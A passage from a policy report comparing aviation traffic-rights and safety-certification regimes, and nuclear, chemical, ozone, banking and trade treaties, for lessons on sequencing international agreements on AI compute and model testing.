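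Even that number is unsettled. Brookings cites a 2012 paper by the same three economists that put the adjusted fall at 32 per cent, and a 2007 study by Whalen found that fares rose after accounting for competition and airline alliances. Most of the evidence suggests that travel became cheaper or better, but the estimates vary too much to rely on one percentage. The studies also measure the effect of opening a market, without comparing whether it was opened through bilateral deals or through a larger group.

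The gains went mostly to travellers and shippers, while the airlines faced the competition. Micco and Serebrisky note that airlines in particular resisted the agreements. Some American airlines later asked the Obama administration to restrict the rights of Middle Eastern carriers that had Open Skies access.

### The club that few joined

In late 2000 the United States, Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore met in Kona, Hawaii, and negotiated a single agreement in three days. They signed the Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalization of International Air Transportation, or MALIAT, in May 2001. It took effect that December, once the required four of the five had agreed to be bound by it (dates from the New Zealand foreign ministry's *Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalisation of International Air Transportation*). The agreement provides for open routes, open capacity and seventh-freedom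 cargo rights, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalization of International Air Transport*.

In *Address by Murray Denyer to the 20th Annual Conference of ALAANZ*, Denyer recalls that MALIAT's founders hoped a very liberal agreement among a few important countries would encourage more to sign. New Zealand later told an ICAO conference that a country could use MALIAT to open its market to all the members without negotiating with each one. Yet MALIAT's website lists only eight parties: the founders, Tonga, the Cook Islands and Mongolia. Peru and Samoa joined but are no longer members.

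The most likely reason is that MALIAT offered little that outsiders could not get elsewhere. The main benefit was access to the American market, which the United States continued to offer bilaterally. The United States has 135 Open Skies partners but only seven fellow members in MALIAT. A country that signed with the United States alone got most of the benefit without also opening its market to airlines from other members, such as Singapore. MALIAT also made foreign investment in airlines easier, but few governments seem to have wanted that enough to join.

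Joining the agreement did not guarantee access to every member, because an existing party could decline to apply it to a newcomer. Some members went further and signed a protocol that covers seventh-freedom passenger flights and cabotage. MFAT's *Protocol to the Multilateral Agreement on the Liberalisation of International Air Transportation* listed five parties to it in 2007, and the United States was not among them.

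### How Europe became one party

By 1997 the EU's member states had opened all their routes, including domestic ones, to one another's airlines. But each state still made its own agreements with countries outside the EU, and those agreements contained a nationality clause. Germany's agreement with the United States, for example, let the US refuse an airline that Germans did not own or control. So even with a base in Frankfurt, Air France could not have relied on German rights to fly from there to New York.

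The European Commission took eight member states to the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2002 the court ruled that the nationality clauses broke EU law because they denied airlines from other member states equal treatment. It also ruled that only the EU could negotiate a few subjects in seven of the agreements, such as airlines' computer reservation systems, because EU rules already covered them. The court rejected the Commission's claim to authority over all air agreements. But member states could no longer sign the usual text without breaking EU law. In 2003 their governments authorised the Commission to negotiate with the United States on behalf of all of them.

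The United States reached the resulting agreement with the EU and its 27 member states in 2007. It allowed any EU airline to fly from any airport in the EU to any in the United States, and it ended the limits at Heathrow. The EU got less than it wanted on other points. Domestic US routes stayed closed, as the Cato Institute notes, and US law still barred foreigners from holding more than a quarter of a US airline's voting shares.

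This is partly because the United States already had Open Skies deals with many of the member states, so access to Heathrow was one of the few valuable things the EU had left to offer. To address the unresolved issues, the negotiators scheduled a second round of talks and allowed either side to suspend rights if the round failed. The second agreement, in 2010, kept both the ownership limit and the ban on domestic flights. Button (2008), in *The impact of US–EU "Open Skies" agreement on airline market structures*, calls progress since the 1970s "uneven and spasmodic", and progress was not very different in the years after he wrote.

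In October 2022 the EU and ASEAN's member states signed what both sides presented as the first air transport agreement between two blocs. It removes limits on direct flights between the two regions and allows some fifth-freedom flights. Covering every pairing of the 27 EU states and ten ASEAN states with bilateral deals would have taken 270 treaties, of which more than 140 already existed. The two groups negotiated as blocs, but ASEAN as an organisation did not sign. The parties are the EU and its member states on one side and ASEAN's member states on the other.

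States still conduct most air diplomacy bilaterally. Since 2008, ICAO has held yearly events where delegations meet many partners in one place. One event produced 521 new agreements, according to Asian Aviation's *ICAO* (2024), and ICAO reported that 87 states attended another in November 2025. These events have made separate deals easier to negotiate, which weakens one of the main reasons for replacing them.

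### How far the comparison with compute goes

States exchange traffic rights for rights of the same kind, and they can withdraw them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU, Canada and the United States closed their airspace to Russian airlines within days, and Russia closed its own to theirs. In ordinary times, the ability to retaliate in this way does much to keep such agreements in force.

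Compute supply is one-sided, because a country that buys American chips usually has none to withhold in return. It can retaliate only by other means, such as restricting access to its market, withholding minerals or suspending the safety duties it has accepted. A few countries have more leverage, such as the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. But for most states, a compute agreement would need to include a penalty for a supplier that stops delivering, because they could not respond in kind.

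Aircraft are a closer parallel to chips than landing rights are. When sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to end their Russian contracts in March 2022, some 400 of their planes, worth around $10 billion, were in Russia. Russian airlines kept most of them and continued to fly them. Suppliers could still refuse to sell spare parts and new aircraft, just as a chip supplier can refuse to sell its next generation of chips, but neither can take back what it has already delivered. Cloud access is more like a landing right because the provider can cut it off.

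Advanced chips also differ from most air traffic rights in being scarce. The United States could offer the same text to 135 partners because one more airline over the Atlantic usually didn't reduce what the others could fly. Heathrow was an exception because it had too few landing slots for the airlines that wanted them, and access stayed restricted until 2008. Advanced chips are more like Heathrow's slots, since a supplier cannot promise every partner as many as it wants. An agreement on compute therefore needs a rule for dividing the supply, which the Open Skies texts could leave out.

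## How do states come to trust each other's aircraft safety certificates?

An airline with the right to land in a country also needs that country to accept its aircraft as safe. Delegates at the 1944 Chicago conference failed to settle commercial traffic rights, but they agreed that states should recognise one another's safety certificates if these met common minimum standards. For almost fifty years, no outsider regularly checked whether states applied those standards. The United States, ICAO and the EU have since introduced checks, and some regulators with similar systems have agreed to rely on each other's findings.

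### A common minimum and a right to differ

ICAO's governing council adopts safety standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention, covering pilots' licences, airline operations, airworthiness and other subjects. Under Article 33, states must recognise an airworthiness certificate or crew licence issued by the country where an aircraft is registered, if that country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Without this rule, an airline that flew to forty countries might need forty certificates for each aircraft.

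A state can depart from a standard, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules has sixty days to report this. ICAO can therefore tighten its standards without waiting for every government to ratify the change. The same ability would be useful in an AI treaty with a compute threshold.

A state that departs from the standards risks losing recognition of its certificates. Other states may turn away aircraft or crew whose certificates fall short, according to a 1948 New Zealand document in the digital archive Papers Past. The convention also required states to attach to each certificate a statement of how it differed from the standards, but by 1948 governments were already looking for an alternative.

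However, Article 33 has a large gap because it concerns only a country's requirements. A country can have strict requirements on paper but too few inspectors to enforce them.

### Inspecting the inspectors

In January 1990 a plane flown by the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, New York, killing 73 people. The crash raised questions about how the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), supervised foreign airlines. In August 1992 the FAA began to assess those airlines' home regulators. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessments (IASA) Program* explains that the agency assesses a country's ability to apply International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standards, not the individual airline. A well-run airline can therefore suffer because its government's inspectors are weak, which gives it a reason to lobby for better ones.

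The FAA has published its ratings since 1994. Category 1 countries meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 countries do not. An airline from a Category 2 country cannot start new services to the United States, and American airlines cannot sell seats on its flights under their own flight codes. Existing services may continue with extra inspections. According to *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA)*, if the faults persist, the FAA recommends that the Department of Transportation suspend or revoke the airlines' authority to fly to the United States. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh and six Eastern Caribbean states that share one regulator among the Category 2 countries as of April 2025.

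The FAA acted alone, but it judged other countries by ICAO's standards, which they had already accepted. This made it harder for them to dismiss a poor rating as American protectionism.

ICAO ran a voluntary assessment programme in the 1990s, and its assembly made audits mandatory in 1998. ICAO's *USOAP Background and Evolution* says the mandatory audits began in January 1999 "in response to widespread concerns" about safety oversight. American pressure was probably one reason governments agreed, since an audit by a body they all belonged to was easier to accept than one by the FAA. Warwick, reporting on the assembly for FlightGlobal, wrote that the audits gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers, although ICAO has no market from which to exclude anyone.

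ICAO's auditors began with licensing, operations and airworthiness, and in 2005 they extended their work to every annex that concerns safety. By January 2025 they had worked in 187 member states, or 97 per cent, according to ICAO. Governments took longer to accept publicity, and had to release summaries of their audits only from March 2008, as Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reported. The early excerpts it described came from audits in 1999–2001 and follow-up visits up to 2004, so some findings were years old when the public first saw them.

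The EU published its first list of banned airlines in March 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. In June 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, including 126 from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. A banned airline can sometimes still serve Europe by hiring an approved operator's aircraft and crew.

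| Programme | Start | What it assesses | Consequence of a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US assessments | 1992 | Regulators of countries whose airlines serve the US market | No new services to the United States |
| ICAO's mandatory audits | 1999 | Safety oversight in every member state | Published findings |
| EU Air Safety List | 2006 | Single airlines, or all airlines from one country | A full or partial ban from EU airspace |

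The EU's listing of Russian airlines shows how hard it is to keep safety apart from politics. In April 2022 the Commission added 21 Russian airlines to its air safety list because they were flying foreign-owned aircraft, including leased aircraft that Russia had kept after sanctions, without valid airworthiness certificates. The EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, insisted that the decision was technical and not another sanction, according to Euro2day's *Μπλόκο σε 21 ρωσικές αεροπορικές εταιρίες από την Κομισιόν*. The safety grounds were real, but the EU had already closed its airspace to Russian airlines, so the listing added little in practice.

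### Did the checks make flying safer?

Some regulators have responded to the loss of market access. Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven airlines certified, while trying to end the EU's ban, according to ch-aviation (2026). The Commission lifted the ban in June 2026. It also says that countries under scrutiny often improve their oversight to avoid being listed, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026), though here the Commission is judging its own policy.

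But Kyrgyzstan had been on the list for twenty years. The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 and returned it to Category 1 in September 2023, a little over two years later. Mexican airlines depend heavily on American routes, which may explain part of the difference, and Mexico probably also had less to fix.

Bans may also influence passengers. In a survey cited in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book a flight with a listed airline, but just 12 per cent said they check the list before flying.

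Showing that a ban prevented crashes is much harder, because crashes are so rare. The worldwide average was recently one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). At that rate, a country with 50,000 flights a year would have one fatal crash every 50 to 60 years. Even if its airlines were ten times as dangerous as the average, it would have one every five or six years. A few years without a crash are therefore weak evidence that oversight has improved. Researchers can pool data from many countries, but they then have to allow for the fact that banned countries start with unusually poor oversight and some would have improved anyway.

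The length of the EU's list is also a poor measure, because one decision about a country with many small airlines can add more airlines than years of progress elsewhere remove. The list grew from 117 airlines in April 2022 to 154 in June 2026, but 34 of the 154 are from Tanzania, which the EU added in 2025.

### Accepting another regulator's findings

ICAO's standards are too general for a regulator to approve a new airliner based only on another country's certificate. The United States and European countries have their own detailed design codes, and manufacturers don't want to repeat every test for each regulator, so governments make bilateral safety agreements.

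The United States first made agreements with individual European countries. The list of earlier agreements attached to FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* covers fifteen EU members and goes back to a 1957 agreement with Spain. Some countries expanded their cooperation in stages. Ireland, for example, signed a general safety agreement with the United States in 1997 and procedures for aircraft maintenance in 1999.

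In November 2003, the European Commission asked for permission to negotiate a single agreement with the United States, according to the European Parliament's *EC/USA agreement* (2007). The two sides signed it in June 2008, and it took effect in May 2011, at first only for aircraft approvals and maintenance, according to EU Monitor's *EU position within the Bilateral Oversight Board with the USA* (2019). The process took seven and a half years even though the parties had cooperated for decades. They later extended the agreement to pilot licensing, airline operations and air traffic management.

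Each side accepts the other's findings but not necessarily its standards. Suppose European rules required a stronger seat than American rules did. The FAA could test an American seat against the European rule, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would accept the result, but it would not have to accept a seat that met only the American rule.

The amount of checking depends on the product. The two regulators accept most of each other's approvals of parts and repairs without a separate review. For a new aircraft design, the importing regulator carries out a "validation", which relies as far as possible on the other regulator's tests. If the design counts as "Basic", FAA's *Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* limits this work to eight hours. For other designs, the limit is a quarter of the steps the regulator would take in a full certification of its own.

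EASA keeps a list of topics that take an American design out of the Basic class, and it recently added multicore processors. A similar clause in Law Insider's *Safety Elements review Sample Clauses* includes novel technology and features associated with an earlier accident among the triggers for a fuller review.

The regulators must also maintain confidence in each other. Under EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures For Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, they audit a sample of approvals afterwards and tell each other about significant changes in their rules, organisation or delegation of work. Each regulator may let private companies or individuals make some findings on its behalf. The agreement accepted the delegation systems that existed when it took effect, but new ones must first go through confidence-building measures.

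Each side kept the right to choose its own level of safety. Either may act at once against a danger, as long as it informs the other within 15 days. If they disagree about findings and consultations fail, either can stop accepting them after 30 days' notice. Earlier approvals remain valid.

Trust built under one agreement does not carry over to others. The FAA has no duty to accept Brazil's findings just because EASA does. Regulators could therefore sign many bilateral agreements without creating a club in which all members recognise one another's certificates.

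### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017, and EASA and other foreign regulators validated it. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from a sensor had activated MCAS.

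The Joint Authorities Technical Review included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the EU. They found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule let Boeing assess changes separately without analysing all their effects on the whole aircraft. Boeing made MCAS much more aggressive during development and did not consistently update its safety analyses. The experts warned that an aircraft could comply with every applicable regulation and still be unsafe.

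The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing's own staff, some of whom reportedly worked under undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Because foreign regulators relied on the FAA, a gap in what Boeing told the FAA could affect safety decisions around the world.

Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA to certify the MAX, but they did not wait for the FAA before grounding it. China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to ground the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. China's motives were open to question because it was in a trade dispute with the United States, but Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, but grounded it on 13 March, shortly after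 Canada did.

Other regulators relied less on the FAA when deciding whether the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again. EASA told the FAA in April 2019 that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, and it carried out a broader design review and its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and Brazil followed a week later, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights on the MAX until January 2023. EASA also said it would examine later Boeing aircraft more closely.

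The written agreement changed much less. Under the procedures that took effect in June 2025, EASA and the FAA still treat each other's certifications as their own. EASA could become more cautious without ending the agreement because it had kept the right to examine unusual designs and to act on its own safety concerns.

### From aircraft to AI models

Governments cannot yet copy Article 33 for AI, because they have no agreed minimum standard and no tests that can certify a model as safe.

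But governments could accept each other's findings in the narrower sense used in the US-EU agreement. One institute would report the score a specific version of a model achieved on an agreed test, along with the prompts and tools used. Another government would accept the score without repeating the test, but decide for itself whether the model was safe enough.

Aviation's timescales are harder to apply to AI. Boeing waited almost five years for the MAX's certificate, and airlines fly an airliner for decades, so regulators have time to audit approvals after granting them. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the tests can become outdated just as quickly. It would therefore make more sense to assess the testing institutes, as the FAA assesses foreign regulators, than to audit individual approvals. An institute's staff, independence and access to developers will probably change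 more slowly than the models it tests.

The MAX also shows why updates need scrutiny. A developer may describe a new model as a small change to an old one, but a new tool or a longer memory could make an existing ability more dangerous. Institutes would have to test the whole system again and tell their foreign partners which tests the developer had run itself.

Market bans would be harder to use against the leading AI supplier than against small airlines. The EU loses little by excluding Tanzanian carriers, but a country that excluded American models might lose access to many of the best ones. The FAA's assessments worked partly because other countries needed the American market more than the United States needed their airlines.

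Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX after it had entered service, because an airliner needs permission to use airports and airspace. Governments have no similar control over open-weight models once people have downloaded them, so a government that relied on foreign tests of these models would need more assurance before release.

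## In what order were nuclear, chemical, ozone, banking and trade regimes built?

Aviation alone cannot show which order works best, because governments agreed on technical standards together and on traffic rights mostly in pairs. The regimes for nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, the ozone layer, bank capital and trade in technology provide more cases to compare. Some began with two states and others with a larger group, and in each, many of the later members joined for reasons other than goodwill.

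### Nuclear weapons

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals, which opened that August. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The hotline agreement did not require either side to give up weapons or any other state to take part.

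A ban on nuclear tests was harder because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, which had been discussing one since 1958, could not agree how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. Without inspections, they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In July 1963 they left underground tests out and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

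The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, opened it to all states three days later and brought it into force in October. More than a hundred governments soon signed. Most of them had no weapons to test, so they gave up almost nothing by joining. France and China, which would have had to restrict their weapons programmes, refused. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their own tests underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

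The three founders also kept a veto over amendments. When other members tried in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, American opposition was enough to stop them. A separate 1996 treaty bans all tests, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Any one of them can therefore block it, and it is still not in force thirty years later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 placed much heavier obligations on the states that joined later. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1967. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. In the final text, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear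 powers would negotiate towards disarmament. They also got a 25-year limit on the treaty's term, which the members made indefinite in 1995. The treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it.

Finke argues that states accepted inspections because they strongly believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Without that belief, they might have thought inspections too costly or intrusive. The belief was probably necessary, but it was not enough to bring every state into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

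In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports. They published their guidelines in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. This narrow group came after the broad Non-Proliferation Treaty and filled a gap in it. It could also include France, which sold reactors but had not signed the treaty. But the group decides by consensus, and in 2008, under pressure from the United States, its strongest member, it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities.

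### Chemical weapons

Negotiators in Geneva had worked on a worldwide ban on chemical weapons for years before the two countries with the largest stocks made separate deals with each other. The Soviet Union had roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States roughly 30,000. In September 1989 their foreign ministers met in Wyoming and agreed to exchange data on these stocks and let each other's inspectors visit. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut each stock to 5,000 tonnes, which would have removed about 85 per cent of the total.

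The 1990 agreement never took effect. The two sides did not settle the details of inspection, American officials doubted that the Soviet and later Russian data were complete, and the worldwide convention overtook the bilateral deal. Still, the agreement showed the negotiators in Geneva that both large owners were willing to destroy most of their weapons and to let foreigners watch. They finished the convention in 1992, and states began signing it in January 1993.

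One term of the bilateral deal made the wider talks harder. It would have let each side keep a reserve of 500 tonnes until enough other states capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention. Other governments objected to a second treaty that let a few states keep weapons that all others had to renounce. Bush gave up the reserve in May 1991. A term that suits two founders can therefore keep other states from joining, and in this case the founders had to change it before the text was finished.

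The Chemical Weapons Convention attracted members partly through trade restrictions. Parties may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-parties, and since 2000 this ban has also covered a second list of chemicals, some of which have industrial uses. American chemical companies did not want to lose those exports, so they lobbied for the United States to ratify.

The drafters set the Chemical Weapons Convention to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, regardless of which states had ratified. The United States and Russia had begun the process with each other, but neither had ratified when Hungary became the 65th state to do so in October 1996. The US Senate now had a deadline, because a country that was not a party at the start would have no say in setting up the new inspectorate. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect in April 1997, and Russia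 followed in November.

Russia and the United States both missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012 for destroying their stocks. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons again afterwards, so the convention has not stopped all its members from using them.

### The ozone layer

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. By the early 1980s scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A small group of governments that had already restricted CFCs in spray cans, including the United States, Canada and several Nordic countries, were the first to press for international limits. The European Community, which had its own large producers, resisted. The two sides could agree only on the Vienna Convention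 of March 1985, which required research and cooperation but no cuts.

Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption in 1986. The first condition prevented two or three large consumers from starting alone, and the second prevented many countries that used few CFCs from starting without the large consumers. Only a party with more than a third of consumption could have blocked the protocol by itself. The parties met both conditions, and the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after it was signed.

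Parties to the Montreal Protocol had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. This put pressure on countries that exported such goods, and is probably part of why South Korea joined in 1992. The restrictions also made it easier to solve Nordhaus's problem of punishing outsiders, because producers inside the group were glad to lose competitors from countries that had accepted no limits.

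China and India were less vulnerable. They could make their own CFCs, they had large home markets, and they wanted to supply refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people who had none. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but that had not persuaded them to join. In London in June 1990, the parties created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

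The duties became stricter while membership grew. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Under the theory of clubs set out earlier, stricter duties should have driven members away unless the benefits of membership also grew. The fund was one benefit, but the cost of complying had also fallen. DuPont, the largest producer, had announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and chemical companies expected to sell the replacements.

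It took until 2009 for every UN member to ratify the Montreal Protocol. Smugglers sold CFCs in rich countries in the 1990s, and Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The trade restrictions had brought countries into the protocol but did not ensure that every factory complied.

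### Bank capital

A bank's capital is its own money, which can absorb losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Requiring more capital makes a country's banks safer but makes it harder for them to compete with foreign banks. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, argued that by the 1980s new financial instruments had made national regulation largely ineffective for monitoring global banks, and that this prompted governments to discuss common rules.

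Regulators from a dozen rich countries had already been meeting as the Basel Committee since the mid-1970s. When the committee began, those countries' banks did roughly 90 per cent of international banking. But the committee's members defined capital differently, and each preferred a definition that suited its own banks.

The United States and Britain went ahead without the others. On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks in Washington and London, they announced a proposed common measure of capital, according to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987). The two governments supervised New York and London, where every large international bank wanted to do business. American and British regulators could therefore apply the new standard to foreign banks too, even if those banks' governments had not helped to write it.

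Japan had the most to fear from this, because its banks were among the largest in the world and had little capital by American standards. It joined the United States and Britain in talks during 1987 and won an important concession that let banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of their capital. This suited Japanese banks, which owned many shares that had risen in value. The Basel Committee published a proposal in December and the final accord in July 1988, eighteen months after the Anglo-American announcement.

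Banks had until the end of 1992 to hold capital worth 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed capital of 8 for a loan of 100 to a company, 4 for a home mortgage of the same size, and none for a loan to a rich country's government.

The standard spread far beyond the countries that wrote it. Quillin, who studied the accord as soft law, notes that over 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had organised a campaign to spread it. He says regulators everywhere want to be seen enforcing it. That helps to explain the spread, but a regulator can adopt a rule for its reputation and then apply it loosely. Between 1988 and 1995, regulatory pressure raised the capital ratios of weak banks in Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States, but not in France and Italy.

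The rule also required no more capital for a loan to a company close to bankruptcy than for a loan to a very safe one, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier borrower. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that the accord encouraged banks to take greater risks without holding correspondingly more capital, and failed to put competing banks on an equal footing. Cato generally opposes regulation, but the basic complaint was common, and the committee began replacing the accord in 1999. Japan's concession also turned out badly for its banks, which lost much of this capital when share prices collapsed after 1989.

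### The Information Technology Agreement

Trade negotiators had often tried to remove tariffs one industry at a time. During the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, the United States proposed this for electronics, but the European Union refused. The WTO's *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012) describes how American computer companies then lobbied their government to try again and recruited their counterparts in Europe, Japan and Canada.

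The four largest traders, Canada, the EU, Japan and the United States, began talks in February 1996. They planned to build support in "concentric circles", starting with themselves. A bilateral semiconductor agreement between the United States and Japan was due to expire in July, and the EU would not support the wider agreement unless it could take part in the renewal. This dispute led the four to suspend their work on tariffs. They resumed it only after the United States had settled with Japan in August and, informally, with the EU in September.

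The negotiators also had trouble defining the products. Everyone agreed to exclude consumer electronics, but a personal computer could by then play music and receive television. They eventually used two lists, one of customs codes and one of products that the agreement would cover however customs offices classified them.

The four needed other countries to join. Under WTO rules, a member that lowers a tariff must generally lower it for all other members, so countries that kept their own tariffs would still benefit. The founders therefore required participants to represent approximately 90 per cent of world trade in the products by 1 April 1997. Outsiders could then free ride on no more than about a tenth of the trade. But any trader with more than a tenth could block the agreement by staying out, and a few smaller ones could do so together.

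This made East Asian exporters essential, and at first they preferred to wait. Leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum endorsed the plan in November 1996, after Clinton and the Japanese prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, lobbied them personally. Developing countries also got more time to reduce some tariffs. In December, 14 participants, counting the EU's fifteen members as one, signed the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996). They accounted for well over 80 per cent of the trade.

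The declaration had the WTO's staff calculate the percentage from the most recent data, and let the participants go ahead if it fell "somewhat short" of 90. They did not need this leeway, because by early April they had approved 25 tariff schedules covering more than 92 per cent of the trade, according to the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997). The process had taken the four only fourteen months from their first meeting.

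Updating the agreement took much longer. The participants had planned regular reviews of the product list but did not agree on a major expansion until 2015. WTO's *Panama submits request to join Expansion of the Information Technology Agreement* (2026) counts 84 members in the original agreement and 56 in the expansion, which covers 201 more products. Almost thirty years after the signing, the committee is still trying to resolve differences over how to classify some products on the original agreement's second list.

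### An agreement that members cannot put into the rulebook

A later group of WTO members has had much more difficulty with rules for electronic commerce. They announced their plan in January 2019 and have since agreed on a text. It covers matters such as electronic signatures and paperless customs, and bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between its parties. In February 2025 and again in December, they asked the WTO's General Council, on which every member sits, to add the text to the organisation's rulebook. Each time the council failed to reach the necessary consensus, according to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026).

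On 28 March 2026, at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, 66 WTO members decided to bring the Agreement on E-Commerce into force among themselves while still seeking its formal adoption. They cover about 70 per cent of global trade, according to DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), but do not include the United States. India had been a main opponent of formal adoption. CNA's *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules* quotes a senior European diplomat's message to states that use consensus to block progress: "we will proceed anyway".

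The WTO's E-Commerce agreement is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, which the participants hope to reach by mid-2027 (Omnitrans, *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force*, 2026). Switzerland is consulting its public until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

The number of participants has risen to 67, about 40 per cent of the WTO's members, but opposition to the interim arrangements has spread too. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that in July Pakistan objected to the WTO's director-general receiving the ratifications, and WTO staff supporting the agreement, without the other members' consent, though it had no objection to the rules themselves. By October the proposal for formal adoption was still blocked. The United States argued that the director-general therefore had no authority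 to take on this role, and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

Much of the contrast with the Information Technology Agreement comes from what each group needed from outsiders. Members of that agreement carried it out by cutting their own tariffs, and outsiders benefited without doing anything. The e-commerce group wants to add its agreement to the WTO rulebook and use WTO institutions, so it needs the consent of states that gain little from the agreement and worry about the precedent. A larger group would not necessarily solve this. 129 WTO members support a separate agreement on investment, but India has still kept it out of the rulebook, as The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts* reports. States that agree on AI rules in a small group could meet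 the same obstacle if they later want a worldwide body to adopt them.

### Why successful precedents can mislead

Apart from the e-commerce text, these are mostly regimes that people cite because they worked. Choosing cases that worked can make a particular sequence look more effective than it is. Suppose that governments begin twenty regimes with a bilateral deal and four succeed, while they begin five with worldwide talks and one succeeds. The success rate is one in five either way. But someone who studied only the five successes would find that four had begun bilaterally, and might conclude that starting bilaterally works better.

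Failures are harder to collect because many of them produced no treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 without reaching agreement. Multilateral talks on inspections for the biological weapons ban collapsed in 2001 after more than six years. The Uruguay Round is one of the few cases with a nearly complete count of successes and failures. The WTO reports that twelve of the round's single-industry proposals succeeded and about fifteen failed, including the one for electronics. Fewer than half succeeded, even though the negotiators came almost entirely from rich countries and were mostly bargaining over tariffs.

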